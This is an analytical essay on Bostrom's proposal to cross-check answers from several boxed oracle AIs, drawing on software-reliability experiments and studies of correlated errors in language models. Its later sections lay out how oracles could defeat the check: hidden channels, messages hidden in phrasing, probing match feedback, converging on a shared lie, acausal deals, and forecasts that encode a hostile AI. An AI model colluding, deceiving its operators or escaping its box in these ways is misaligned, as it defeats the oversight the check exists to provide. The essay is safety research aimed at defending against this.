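# Bostrom's proposal to cross-check answers from multiple independent oracles

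## What Bostrom proposed, and why agreement should count as evidence

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 147), the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly suggested building several oracles, asking them all the same question, and showing people the answer only if every oracle gives the same one. He was concerned that an oracle that knows far more than its users could slant its answers to serve its own ends, and that the users would have no easy way to notice. He thought that agreement among oracles that cannot communicate with one another might be a sign that their answer is true.

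Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic, and an internet search engine as a very partial one for general knowledge. His chapter is mostly about an oracle with general superintelligence, which would surpass humans across the whole range of subjects they might ask it about. Such a system might answer in free text, or it might answer only yes or no, which would take a single bit, with perhaps a few more to express its confidence. The answer format makes a considerable difference to how strongly agreement between oracles counts as evidence.

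### Why an oracle looks easier to control

Bostrom compares oracles with two kinds of AI that act. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad and possibly very long-range objectives without waiting for commands. On pages 146 to 148, he gives two reasons to think an oracle is easier to control than either.

One is that its goal could be simpler. The designers want truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise as little effect on the world as possible. They might partly achieve this by limiting the oracle to a preloaded stock of information, such as a snapshot of the internet, and a maximum number of computing steps. They could also give it the goal of answering one question and then stopping, so that it has no reason to manipulate people into asking easier questions, as it would if it aimed for accuracy over all the questions it would ever face.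 To ask a second question, the operators reset the machine and load the new question into its memory.

The other reason is that an oracle suits capability control, Bostrom's term for methods that limit what an AI can do rather than shape its goals. The obvious method is boxing, which confines the AI so that it can affect the world only through a restricted output channel. An oracle loses little of its usefulness in a box because it only has to answer questions, whereas a genie would lose most of its usefulness.

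Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, also argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) that people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values before they called it safe, but they could all call an oracle safe if it stayed in its box and answered accurately. Armstrong uses the length of the description as a rough measure of difficulty and concludes that a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. He cautions against taking the measure too literally, which seems right, since a short specification can still be hard to meet.

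Bostrom gives an example of that. Designers might define "impact" or "designated resources" in terms of the physical objects they know about, and a superintelligence might then revise its basic picture of the world so thoroughly that the definitions no longer refer to what the designers meant. He also does not conclude that oracles are the safest choice overall. An oracle gives its operator great power, and on page 158 he leaves the ranking open.

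### Answers that serve a hidden agenda

Boxing limits what an oracle can do directly, but it does much less to limit what people do after reading its answers. Armstrong describes role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and argued with volunteers who played its gatekeepers. The gatekeepers would receive ten dollars if they kept him in, but he persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games between humans are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they suggest that a text channel gives less protection than it seems to.

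Bostrom's proposal addresses the danger that an oracle could manipulate its users without leaving its box. It could choose its answers to steer them towards a goal they know nothing about, for example by recommending the wrong medicine or giving a false forecast that serves that goal. On page 148, Bostrom warns that an AI skilled at social manipulation might need only a few bits of communication to get people to do what it wants.

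In an old argument quoted at length in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky argues that a system powerful enough to give superintelligent answers needs goals in order to decide how to think. It has to choose what knowledge to acquire, how to process it, and which of the countless possible responses to produce. This establishes that something in an oracle must direct its thinking, but not that the oracle would also try to influence the people outside the box. Bostrom treats that possibility as a risk to guard against, without claiming that every oracle would deceive.

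Some slanted answers are easy to catch. If the question is whether a mathematical statement is true, the operators can demand a proof and check it mechanically. If checking takes a lot of resources, they can check a random sample of answers and place some trust in the rest. But Bostrom points out that this sampling cannot produce trustworthy answers to questions nobody can check, because a deceptive oracle may tell the truth only where it expects that people could verify it. Comparing oracles is attractive for these questions because, unlike the other checks, it doesn't require anyone who can recognise the right answer.

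### The proposal, step by step

The designers build multiple oracles, each with slightly different code and a slightly different information base (the data it answers from). They prevent the oracles from communicating and hide some implementation details of each oracle from the others. The operators ask all the oracles the same question. A simple mechanism then compares the answers and shows them to human readers only if they all agree.

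Bostrom asked for oracles that differ "slightly" in their code and "slightly" in their information, not for separately built systems. The word "independent" does not appear in the passage. Three variants of one program would meet his description, even though they may well share its mistakes. He also wrote that any general superintelligence would know that other oracles existed, because it could infer this from what it knew about human society. The secrecy covers messages between the oracles and some of the details about them.

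Bostrom claims that matching answers are evidence of truth because the truth is a Schelling point for oracles. In the theory of coordination, a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that parties who cannot communicate converge on because it stands out to all of them. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms each write down a positive whole number and win a prize if the numbers are the same. Any matching number would win, but both would do well to write 1 because each can expect the other to think of it. Similarly, each oracle can find the truth without hearing from the others, but there are many ways to depart from it, and the oracles may not agree on which is most attractive.

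This argument combines two, which rest on different assumptions. The simpler one is that honest and competent oracles match because they report the same fact, while liars who have not coordinated mostly fail to match, so a match is evidence of honesty. This holds even if the liars don't know their answers will be compared. The other is that an oracle that knows about the comparison, and wants its answer to reach a reader, has to guess what the others will say, and the truth is a good guess. The rule then also gives a dishonest oracle a reason to tell the truth, but only if it would rather have a true answer read than have its answer thrown away.

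Bostrom makes only modest claims for this arrangement. He says it "could" be a way to "slightly mitigate" the threat, that coordination "might" then be difficult, and that consensus "might be a sign" of a true answer. These hedges deserve to be taken at face value, since he says in the preface that he placed each of the book's qualifiers deliberately. In the chapter's summary table on page 156, he says only that "weak verification" of answers may be possible. He adds in an endnote on page 286 that peer review among oracles gives no protection where they all fail in the same way.

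### Where the idea came from

The idea predates *Superintelligence* by about three years. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom proposed it in *Thinking Inside the Box*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2012, under the name "Schelling points of multiple OAIs", where OAI stands for oracle AI. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, appeared under Armstrong's name alone in a 2013 volume edited by Vincent Müller. Both papers are slightly older than these dates suggest. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also lists the companion paper under the proceedings of a 2011 conference, and the companion paper cites the longer one with the date 2011.

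The companion paper argues that for a lie to work, every oracle would have to come up with the same one. Armstrong thinks that unlikely if the oracles are "quite different", and especially if their motivations differ and no oracle knows the others' motivations. He writes that they may be compelled to tell the truth under those conditions.

Bostrom's paragraph omits the condition about motivations, which his argument needs. He relies on the oracles disagreeing about which falsehood is most attractive. That presumably depends on their goals, so oracles with slightly different code and the same hidden goal could easily favour the same lie. Armstrong's condition fills this gap, but keeping the oracles ignorant of each other's motivations means restricting the information that reaches them. Elsewhere in the same paper, Armstrong rates that precaution low because a superintelligence could deduce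 a great deal from any question people ask it. He calls the multiple-oracle arrangement a rare case where the restriction would be useful, but he lists the arrangement under "checks and balances", a group of methods he considers probably too uncertain to rely on.

### Three oracles and a hundred lies

Some invented numbers show how strongly the argument depends on the supply of lies. They are an illustration and estimate nothing about real systems.

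Suppose there are three oracles, and either all three are honest and correct or all three are lying. Before asking anything, the operators think these two possibilities equally likely. Honest oracles always match. Write *q* for the chance that three liars match. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the oracles are lying, given that they have matched, is

0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5) = *q* / (1 + *q*).

The strength of this evidence therefore depends on *q*. Suppose an open question has 100 equally attractive false answers, and each liar picks among them independently. The second liar will match the first once in 100 cases, and so will the third. All three will therefore agree once in 10,000 cases. If they do agree, the chance that they are lying falls from 50% to about 0.01%.

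If the question is yes/no, there is only one false answer, so three liars always give it, and *q* is 1. Seeing three matching answers therefore leaves the operators' estimate unchanged at 50%.

Finally, if one of the 100 falsehoods in the earlier example appeals to every liar, so that each picks it 90% of the time, three liars agree in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and agreement leaves a 42% chance that they are lying. The other 99 falsehoods are still available, but they do almost nothing to make agreement stronger evidence of truth.

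| What the liars can say | Chance that three liars agree | Chance of lying after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equally attractive falsehoods | 0.01% | about 0.01% |
| One falsehood (a yes/no question) | 100% | 50% |
| 100 falsehoods, one of which draws each liar 90% of the time | about 73% | about 42% |

More oracles help only in some of these cases. With 100 equally attractive lies, a fourth oracle makes accidental agreement another 100 times rarer. With one favourite lie, each additional oracle multiplies the chance of agreement by only 0.9, so the operators would need 44 oracles to push the chance of lying below 1%. On the yes/no question, even a thousand oracles would give the operators no information.

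The example makes the unfavorable assumption that the oracles are either all honest or all dishonest. If the rule requires unanimity, a single honest and correct oracle is enough to block a false answer. Suppose instead that each of the three oracles independently has a 10% chance of lying on a yes/no question. All three lie in 0.1% of cases and all three tell the truth in 72.9%, so an agreed answer is false only about 0.14% of the time. Yes/no agreement is therefore quite valuable if the oracles lie independently, but worthless if they always lie together, and variants of one program seem closer to the second case.

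Armstrong's condition about motivations helps for a similar reason. If the odds are even again but the dishonest oracles have unrelated agendas, each is as likely to say yes as no. They then all agree a quarter of the time, and half of those agreements are true by chance. An agreed answer is now false in 10% of cases, compared with 50% when the dishonest oracles all wanted the false answer.

### The trouble with yes or no

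This is awkward, because Armstrong and Bostrom both see good reasons to keep an oracle's answers short. Armstrong suggests limiting the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that an attempt at social engineering would take much longer. Allowing any further output, even the first three figures of a probability estimate, raises the risk that the oracle will hide a message in its answers. Bostrom lists yes/no oracles among the variations worth considering, and notes that yes/no questions can save the designers from having to define what makes one truthful answer more useful than another.

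He also relies on short answers to defend the comparison itself. In endnote 5 to chapter 10, he explains why a "consensus method" would be harder to apply to genies and sovereigns. An AI that acts can often reach its objective by many sequences of basic actions, such as different patterns of electrical signals to its motors, and nearly all of them work equally well. Slightly different agents may choose different sequences for legitimate reasons and so fail to agree. An appropriately formulated question, by contrast, would usually have a small number of suitable answers, such as "yes" and "no".

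The endnote is right that honest oracles agree more often when there are fewer acceptable answers, but it omits that lying oracles also agree more often when they have fewer answers to choose from. The comparison therefore needs a question with one true answer and many false ones. "Is this compound safe to heat?" is a poor choice, and "At what temperature, to the nearest degree, does it decompose?" is much better. Even adding Armstrong's third option, "undetermined", helps. If the truth is yes and liars choose evenly between the two other answers, they agree a quarter of the time, and agreement leaves a 20% chance that the oracles are lying, compared with 50% when the only options are yes and no.

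Allowing more possible answers also gives an oracle more bits that it could use to influence its reader. A yes/no answer carries one bit, while an answer with 101 possibilities, one true and 100 false, carries nearly seven. Comparing the oracles' answers offsets part of this risk, because a message that only one oracle tries to send will not match the others' answers. The case for short answers is therefore fairly straightforward with a single oracle, but limiting several oracles to one bit each removes much of what made their agreement informative.

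One compromise would be to compare long answers but show people short ones. The oracles would each give a decomposition temperature, the mechanism would check that the figures match, and the operators would learn only whether the agreed figure is above 200 degrees. Oracles that lied to get the answer "above" would still have to arrive at the same number. Honest oracles would have to match too, and because they work from slightly different information, their figures might differ by a degree. The mechanism would then discard an answer that was essentially correct.

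## Making the oracles different enough

Honest oracles can also agree on a false answer by making the same mistake. The slight differences in code that Bostrom asked for do not by themselves make the oracles' errors independent. Errors are independent when one oracle's mistake on a question does not make another oracle more likely to get it wrong.

There are fairly ordinary reasons to expect worse than that. Some questions are hard for any system because the evidence is thin or misleading. Oracles that learn from the same snapshot of the internet can pick up the same false claims. Oracles trained by the same method will probably have the same weak points, and if the method rewards answers that please human raters, every oracle may come to prefer pleasing answers to true ones. So a shared method could produce a shared goal as well as shared mistakes, without any planning between the oracles.

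### Two oracles that are each wrong 10% of the time

Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two oracles answer yes/no questions and each is wrong on 10% of them. Write *p* for that error rate and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the oracles always err on the same questions. The chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

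Suppose two oracles each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so they agree on 82% of questions, and 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4% of questions and both are right on 86.4%, so 6.9% of the agreed answers are wrong. At that correlation, the second oracle improves rather little on the 10% error rate of a single oracle.

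The operators might not notice that their oracles are correlated. The correlated oracles disagree on only 7.2% of questions, compared with 18% for the independent ones, so anyone who judged a pair by how often it agreed would choose the worse pair.

Correlated errors remain a problem even when the oracles are more accurate. When *p* is small, the formula comes to roughly *ρp*. If each oracle errs once in a thousand questions, two independent oracles will both err on about one question in a million, but two oracles with a correlation of 0.6 will both err on about 600. That rate is still low, but almost entirely because each oracle is accurate, and comparing their answers reduces it very little.

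### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers argued about this problem long before anyone proposed comparing oracles. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Its advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Some argued that testers could treat an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, without checking it by other means. Bostrom's reasoning about oracles is very close to this.

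In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

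Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

Studying at the same university does not explain this, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Capable people can make this mistake independently, because the two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, though not at the limited precision the programs used.

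The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA study most often cited against them had counted faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that they failed independently. Knight and Leveson seem to be right about independence, which was all they claimed to have tested.

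One of the objections is stronger for oracles. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, pointed out that several programs together give a wrong result only if their errors are similar. Knight and Leveson had counted every case where two programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system which produces no output has also failed. That is reasonable for a missile defence system, which has to keep working, but under Bostrom's rule an answer can be withheld, and it would be if two oracles gave different wrong answers. The 1,255 joint failures therefore probably overstate how many false answers such a rule would let through. This doesn't apply to yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always identical.

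The extra programs in the experiment still reduced failures. The average program failed on about 0.07% of cases, while groups of three that decided by majority failed on about 0.004%.

### Why isolation is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model that explains such results. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others. Each input has some chance of making a newly written program fail. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of the square of that chance over all inputs, which exceeds the square of the average by the variance. So if difficulty varies at all, the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their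 programmers never meet.

The two oracles above could easily be in this position. Suppose that 5 questions in every 32 are hard, and that each oracle errs on 64% of the hard questions and never on the others. Each is then wrong on 10% of all questions. The oracles err independently on any given hard question, but their errors have a correlation of 0.6 across all questions. Adding a third oracle of the same kind lowers the share of agreed answers that are wrong from 6.9% to 4.6%. If their errors were independent across all questions, the share with three oracles would be 0.14%.

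### How alike language models err

Nobody has a superintelligent oracle to test, but researchers have measured shared errors in large language models. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They accepted 48 programs, which covered several developers' models and three programming languages, and ran them on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

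It matters whether the programs come from one model or several. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Of these experiments, the same-model test is the closest to Bostrom's "slightly different" oracles, and its result is not encouraging for his proposal.

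The largest study of shared mistakes in answering questions is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. This is a good measure for Bostrom's proposal because comparing oracles' answers would miss the errors they share.

Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture, but on the larger leaderboard these effects were only about 7 and 8 percentage points. Average agreement there was about 30 points above chance, so most of the excess remains when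 the company and architecture differ.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure called CAPA. It takes the probability that two models choose the same option, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone explains. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with capability on both benchmarks.

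Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is weak support for the explanation that strong models fail only on hard questions, where everyone fails. The trend was stronger in models with additional training to follow instructions, which suggests that shared training methods play some part. But their analysis of causes is preliminary, and a faulty answer key could produce some of the same pattern, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error.

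Work from 2026 mostly points the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so averaging 30 estimates was worth about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.
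- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure is probably inflated. Each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so two forecasters who always hovered around 50% would have highly correlated errors even if their small differences were pure noise.

The 0.59 is close to the 0.6 in the invented example, but the two are not interchangeable. Numerical estimates can all be too high without being equal, and a rule requiring equal figures would reject them. This is another reason to prefer questions with many possible answers.

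### What this says about superintelligent oracles

These measurements are good evidence that systems from different developers won't err independently by default. But the measured correlations can't simply be used in the formula for a superintelligence, because the models mostly learned from overlapping text with similar methods, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions or short programs. A superintelligent oracle might correct the misconceptions that today's models share, and it might be trained in a quite different way.

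I think the trend is only weak evidence that superintelligent oracles would share nearly all their errors, because it describes a narrow family of designs. But it makes me less hopeful that greater capability will solve the problem by itself. The errors that remain in a very capable system may be the ones that its evidence and methods make hard to avoid, and a second system with the same evidence and methods would then be a poor check.

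The studies also measure only mistakes, and don't estimate how often two oracles would acquire the same unwanted goal. Shared training could plausibly lead oracles to make the same mistakes and acquire the same goals, but a low rate of shared mistakes on a benchmark would not show that their goals differed.

### What would make them differ, and what it would cost

Designers could make the oracles much more different than Bostrom suggests. Using models from different developers seems to help somewhat, although the developer's name is a poor guide to how much two models' errors will differ. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and tentatively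 concluded that using different architectures may not be enough either.

A better approach may be to measure the differences directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the raw answers of 38 models in pairs, since texts that share more structure compress better together. After correcting for the mix of characters, they found that the pairs furthest apart by this measure had about half as much correlated failure on ten other benchmarks as the closest pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers were almost no help in predicting correlated failure. But even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and the study did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a group more reliable.

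A more basic limit on using different data is that oracles answering questions about the same world need much of the same evidence, and withholding evidence from one of them will usually make it less accurate. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, shows the problem: some of the weakest of its 21 models had distinctive patterns of right and wrong answers but were too inaccurate to be much use in a vote.

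A weaker oracle could still be worth having under a rule that requires agreement. In the earlier example, two oracles are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Replacing one with an oracle that is wrong 30% of the time but errs independently reduces the share of agreed answers that are wrong from 6.9% to 4.5%. It also increases the share of questions on which the oracles disagree from 7.2% to 34%. Operators might accept the extra disagreement where a false answer would be very dangerous.

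Different training goals would address Armstrong's worry about shared motivations most directly, but the designers want every oracle to aim at the truth. They can instead vary how they try to instil that aim. They might reward one oracle for forecasts that come true and another for arguments that survive expert criticism, hoping that the two methods would go wrong in different ways. None of the experiments above tests this.

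Designers will struggle to confirm that they have made the oracles different enough, whatever method they use. They can count shared errors on questions with known answers, but cross-checking is most useful where nobody knows the answer. Very reliable systems also fail together too rarely for anyone to measure the rate. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail.

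Making the oracles different enough would also be expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N independent programs at around N times the cost of one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. That saving does not carry over to oracles. Slight variants of one superintelligence might be cheap once the first exists, but really different ones would need separate research, separate training and probably separate teams, all of which would have to succeed.

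Each additional oracle is also another superintelligence to contain. An escape requires only one box to fail, whereas a false answer gets past the comparison only if every oracle gives it. If each box independently had a 1% chance of failing, three boxes would have about a 3% chance of at least one failure. Precautions designed for one oracle may not suit another with a different architecture, so making the oracles more different, which makes their agreement more informative, could also make each box harder to secure.

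## Keeping the oracles from coordinating

Oracles can share a mistake without meaning to mislead, but they might also mislead deliberately. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate people through their answers in order to gain control over the world. To get a manipulative answer past Bostrom's rule, the oracles would have to collude. Two or more AIs collude when they give matching false or slanted answers to serve their own ends, whether or not they exchange messages.

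Oracles could collude by using a hidden channel, by each choosing a falsehood that stands out to all of them, or by predicting one another's answers from their designs. Bostrom's ban on communication addresses only the hidden channel.

### Hidden channels

Oracles need to exchange very little information to collude. Seven bits are enough to pick out one of 100 false answers, so two lying oracles that could pass that much between their boxes would give the same answer every time. On a yes/no question, a single bit would be enough to signal whether to lie.

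Isolation therefore starts with physical barriers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests keeping the oracle in an electrically shielded cage, filled with inert gas or a vacuum, and giving it no control over moving parts. He prefers crude barriers to clever ones because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced lock with a blinking light, but could not break through a wall without limbs. His proposal isolates a single oracle from the outside world. If there are several, designers must also shield them from each other. The oracles cannot share processors or storage, since one program can signal to another by how heavily it loads a machine they both use.

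Oracles can also communicate through documents if one oracle's published answers end up in another's information base. The essay *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes how advanced AIs could hide messages in ordinary text through subtle changes of phrasing or slightly odd programming idioms. Perhaps only another superintelligence would notice them. Using an extra AI to look for these messages is risky, because a message it finds may persuade it to join in. It is safer to prevent oracles from reading what other oracles have written.

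The comparison itself can help the oracles coordinate, a risk designers could easily overlook. Suppose the oracles learn after each question whether their answers matched. If one liar keeps to a single rule for choosing lies while another tries 100 possible rules in turn, they can find a rule that produces matching lies within about 100 questions. The operators can prevent this by hiding the result from the oracles and resetting them after every question.

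### Falsehoods that stand out

Even perfectly isolated oracles can still coordinate through what they already have in common. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged in their 2012 paper that the answer that would most please the listeners is a Schelling point, just as the truth is. Suppose the managers of a fusion project ask how many years it will take to supply electricity. The true answer is 31, but the managers have published a target of 12. Every oracle has read the target and can guess that the others have too. Oracles that want to please the managers will all say 12, even though they could give dozens of other false answers.

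Oracles are most likely to converge on the truth when they can all calculate it exactly and no other answer stands out, as with a decomposition temperature to the nearest degree. On harder questions, their best estimates may differ while the same convenient falsehood is available to all of them. If three oracles privately estimate the world's population in 2100 at 9.6, 10.3 and 10.9 billion, they can coordinate more easily on an official forecast or a round 10 billion than on the truth.

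Whether an oracle lies also depends on how much it prefers a successful lie to a successful truth. Suppose it values a lie that reaches a reader at 10, a truth that reaches a reader at 1, and a discarded answer at 0. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that all the others will tell the truth, lying has the higher expected value once the chance that they all tell the same lie exceeds 8%. An oracle that cares only about having its answer read will give whichever answer it expects the others to give.

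Under Bostrom's rule, an oracle gains nothing by telling the truth while the others lie, because the mechanism then discards all the answers. Oracles that lie therefore have to arrive at the same lie, but they don't have to trust each other to stick to it. They would need that trust if the designers rewarded an oracle for exposing the others.

Oracles that share a hidden goal may also all see the same false answer as the obvious choice. If two oracles both want more computing power and the operators ask which of 50 research projects to fund, both may name the one that needs the biggest data centre. Even oracles with quite different goals could all say that it is safe to relax their restrictions, because almost any goal is easier to reach with fewer of them. But each would want the resulting power for itself. If the operators asked which oracle should get new hardware, each might name itself,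 and the conflicting answers would expose them. Bostrom's method therefore seems better suited to questions about chemistry than to questions about how tightly to control oracles.

### Cooperation between near-copies

Oracles might also settle on the same lie through acausal coordination, in which each reasons about how the other will reason and no signal passes between them. The usual illustration is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more points whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect.

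Now suppose the players are near-copies that reason in almost the same way. Write *s* for the chance that they make the same choice. A player that cooperates can expect 3*s* points, while a player that defects can expect

*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*.

Cooperating is better if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Each player's choice is strong evidence of the other's, though neither choice causes the other.

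Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is sound, and those who think a player should count only the effects of its own choice still recommend defecting. An oracle might reason this way whether or not it is correct, so designers cannot wait for philosophers to settle the question.

Exact copies with the same information will normally give the same answer without any of this reasoning, but different oracles need a way to settle on one lie. Oesterheld argues that the parties get the full benefit of cooperation only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. Oracles that did this could each work out which lie maximises that sum. But they would have to estimate each other's goals closely enough to arrive at the same lie out of many, and differences in their information would make that harder.

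### Yudkowsky's objection

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Reasoning about what the code probably is may be enough, even if they can't see it. He imagines an AI that designs a nanotechnological system and secretly wants to make staples, and a second AI that checks the design and secretly wants to make paperclips. Even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants, it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through, and a checker that can verify the commitment has a reason to accept.

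Yudkowsky thinks people cannot join a deal like this because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, he would expect them to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

He also gives a version that needs no unusual decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a superhuman checker can see that this new AI will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. This version does not work in Bostrom's arrangement, because no oracle reads another's answer and the mechanism that compares the answers is too simple to make a deal with. The version with commitments might work there if the oracles can model each other from inside their boxes. Hiding some implementation details makes that harder, but if the oracles are slight variants of one program, each could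 learn a lot about the others by examining itself.

*A Common Sense Case* extends the argument to AIs that did not start out alike. It argues that reasoners should become more similar as they improve, because they make fewer mistakes of their own and there is a fact about which action best serves a given goal in a given situation. Superintelligences could then predict each other by consulting their own reasoning. The essay compares them to two suspects in separate interrogation rooms who know each other well enough to invent the same alibi. This is plausible for beliefs about facts but less convincing for choices, because several choices can be equally good, and even two very strong chess programs can pick different moves in the same position.

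The essay also has an argument that doesn't rely on decision theory. It describes a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and eventually they make a deal at its expense. Isolating the oracles, as Bostrom proposes, answers this argument because they never get to negotiate.

### Forecasts that confirm each other

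Oracles could together produce a harmful result even if each one only tries to predict accurately. Suppose one oracle forecasts share prices and another crop yields. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, each predicts what would happen if it gave no answer. But each still assumes that people will read the other's forecast.

The figures in the share price forecast could then encode a hostile AI that would make crop yields match the yield forecast. The figures in the yield forecast could encode the same AI, which would make share prices match the price forecast. The two forecasts form a fixed point, meaning that each is correct given the other.

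A harmful fixed point could exist, but the oracles might still choose a harmless one. For it to cause harm, somebody would also have to extract a program from the figures and run it. One proposed fix is for each oracle to assume that its algorithm returns nothing wherever it runs, including inside another oracle's simulation of it. In that imagined world, the other oracle is effectively alone, so its forecast should be as safe as a single oracle's. A critic replied that this assumes the other oracle knows that the first one returns nothing. The defender then suggested that each oracle search its simulated world for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output, but it is hard to specify exactly what counts as the same computation.

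Bostrom's rule offers a simpler protection. If an oracle supposes that it gives no answer, the oracles cannot all agree and the mechanism shows no answers, so the oracle is forecasting a world in which nobody reads any of them. This protects only against the other oracles in the same group, and another organisation might be running an oracle without such a rule.

### Armstrong's oracle that rejects every deal

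Armstrong worries that oracles could coordinate with outside oracles. He considers counterfactual oracles, which receive a reward only when nobody reads their answer. Suppose there are two, and a random process independently erases each one's answer 1% of the time. When it erases one answer, people still read the other 99% of the time. Each oracle can therefore use its answer to describe an AI that would reward the other for doing the same. Erasing both answers at the same time removes this opportunity, but only if the two oracles are sure that no others exist.

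Armstrong shows that building an oracle to consider only what its own choice causes is not enough to prevent coordination. If another oracle commits itself to the manipulative answer, and the first oracle can predict this, the first does best by giving the same answer.

He proposes an oracle that starts by assuming that it, and anything that reasons as it does, will give a harmless default answer. It works out how the other oracles would respond to that answer, treats their responses as fixed, and chooses its own best answer. Another oracle has nothing to gain from offering this oracle a deal, because this oracle always reasons as if it had already turned the deal down.

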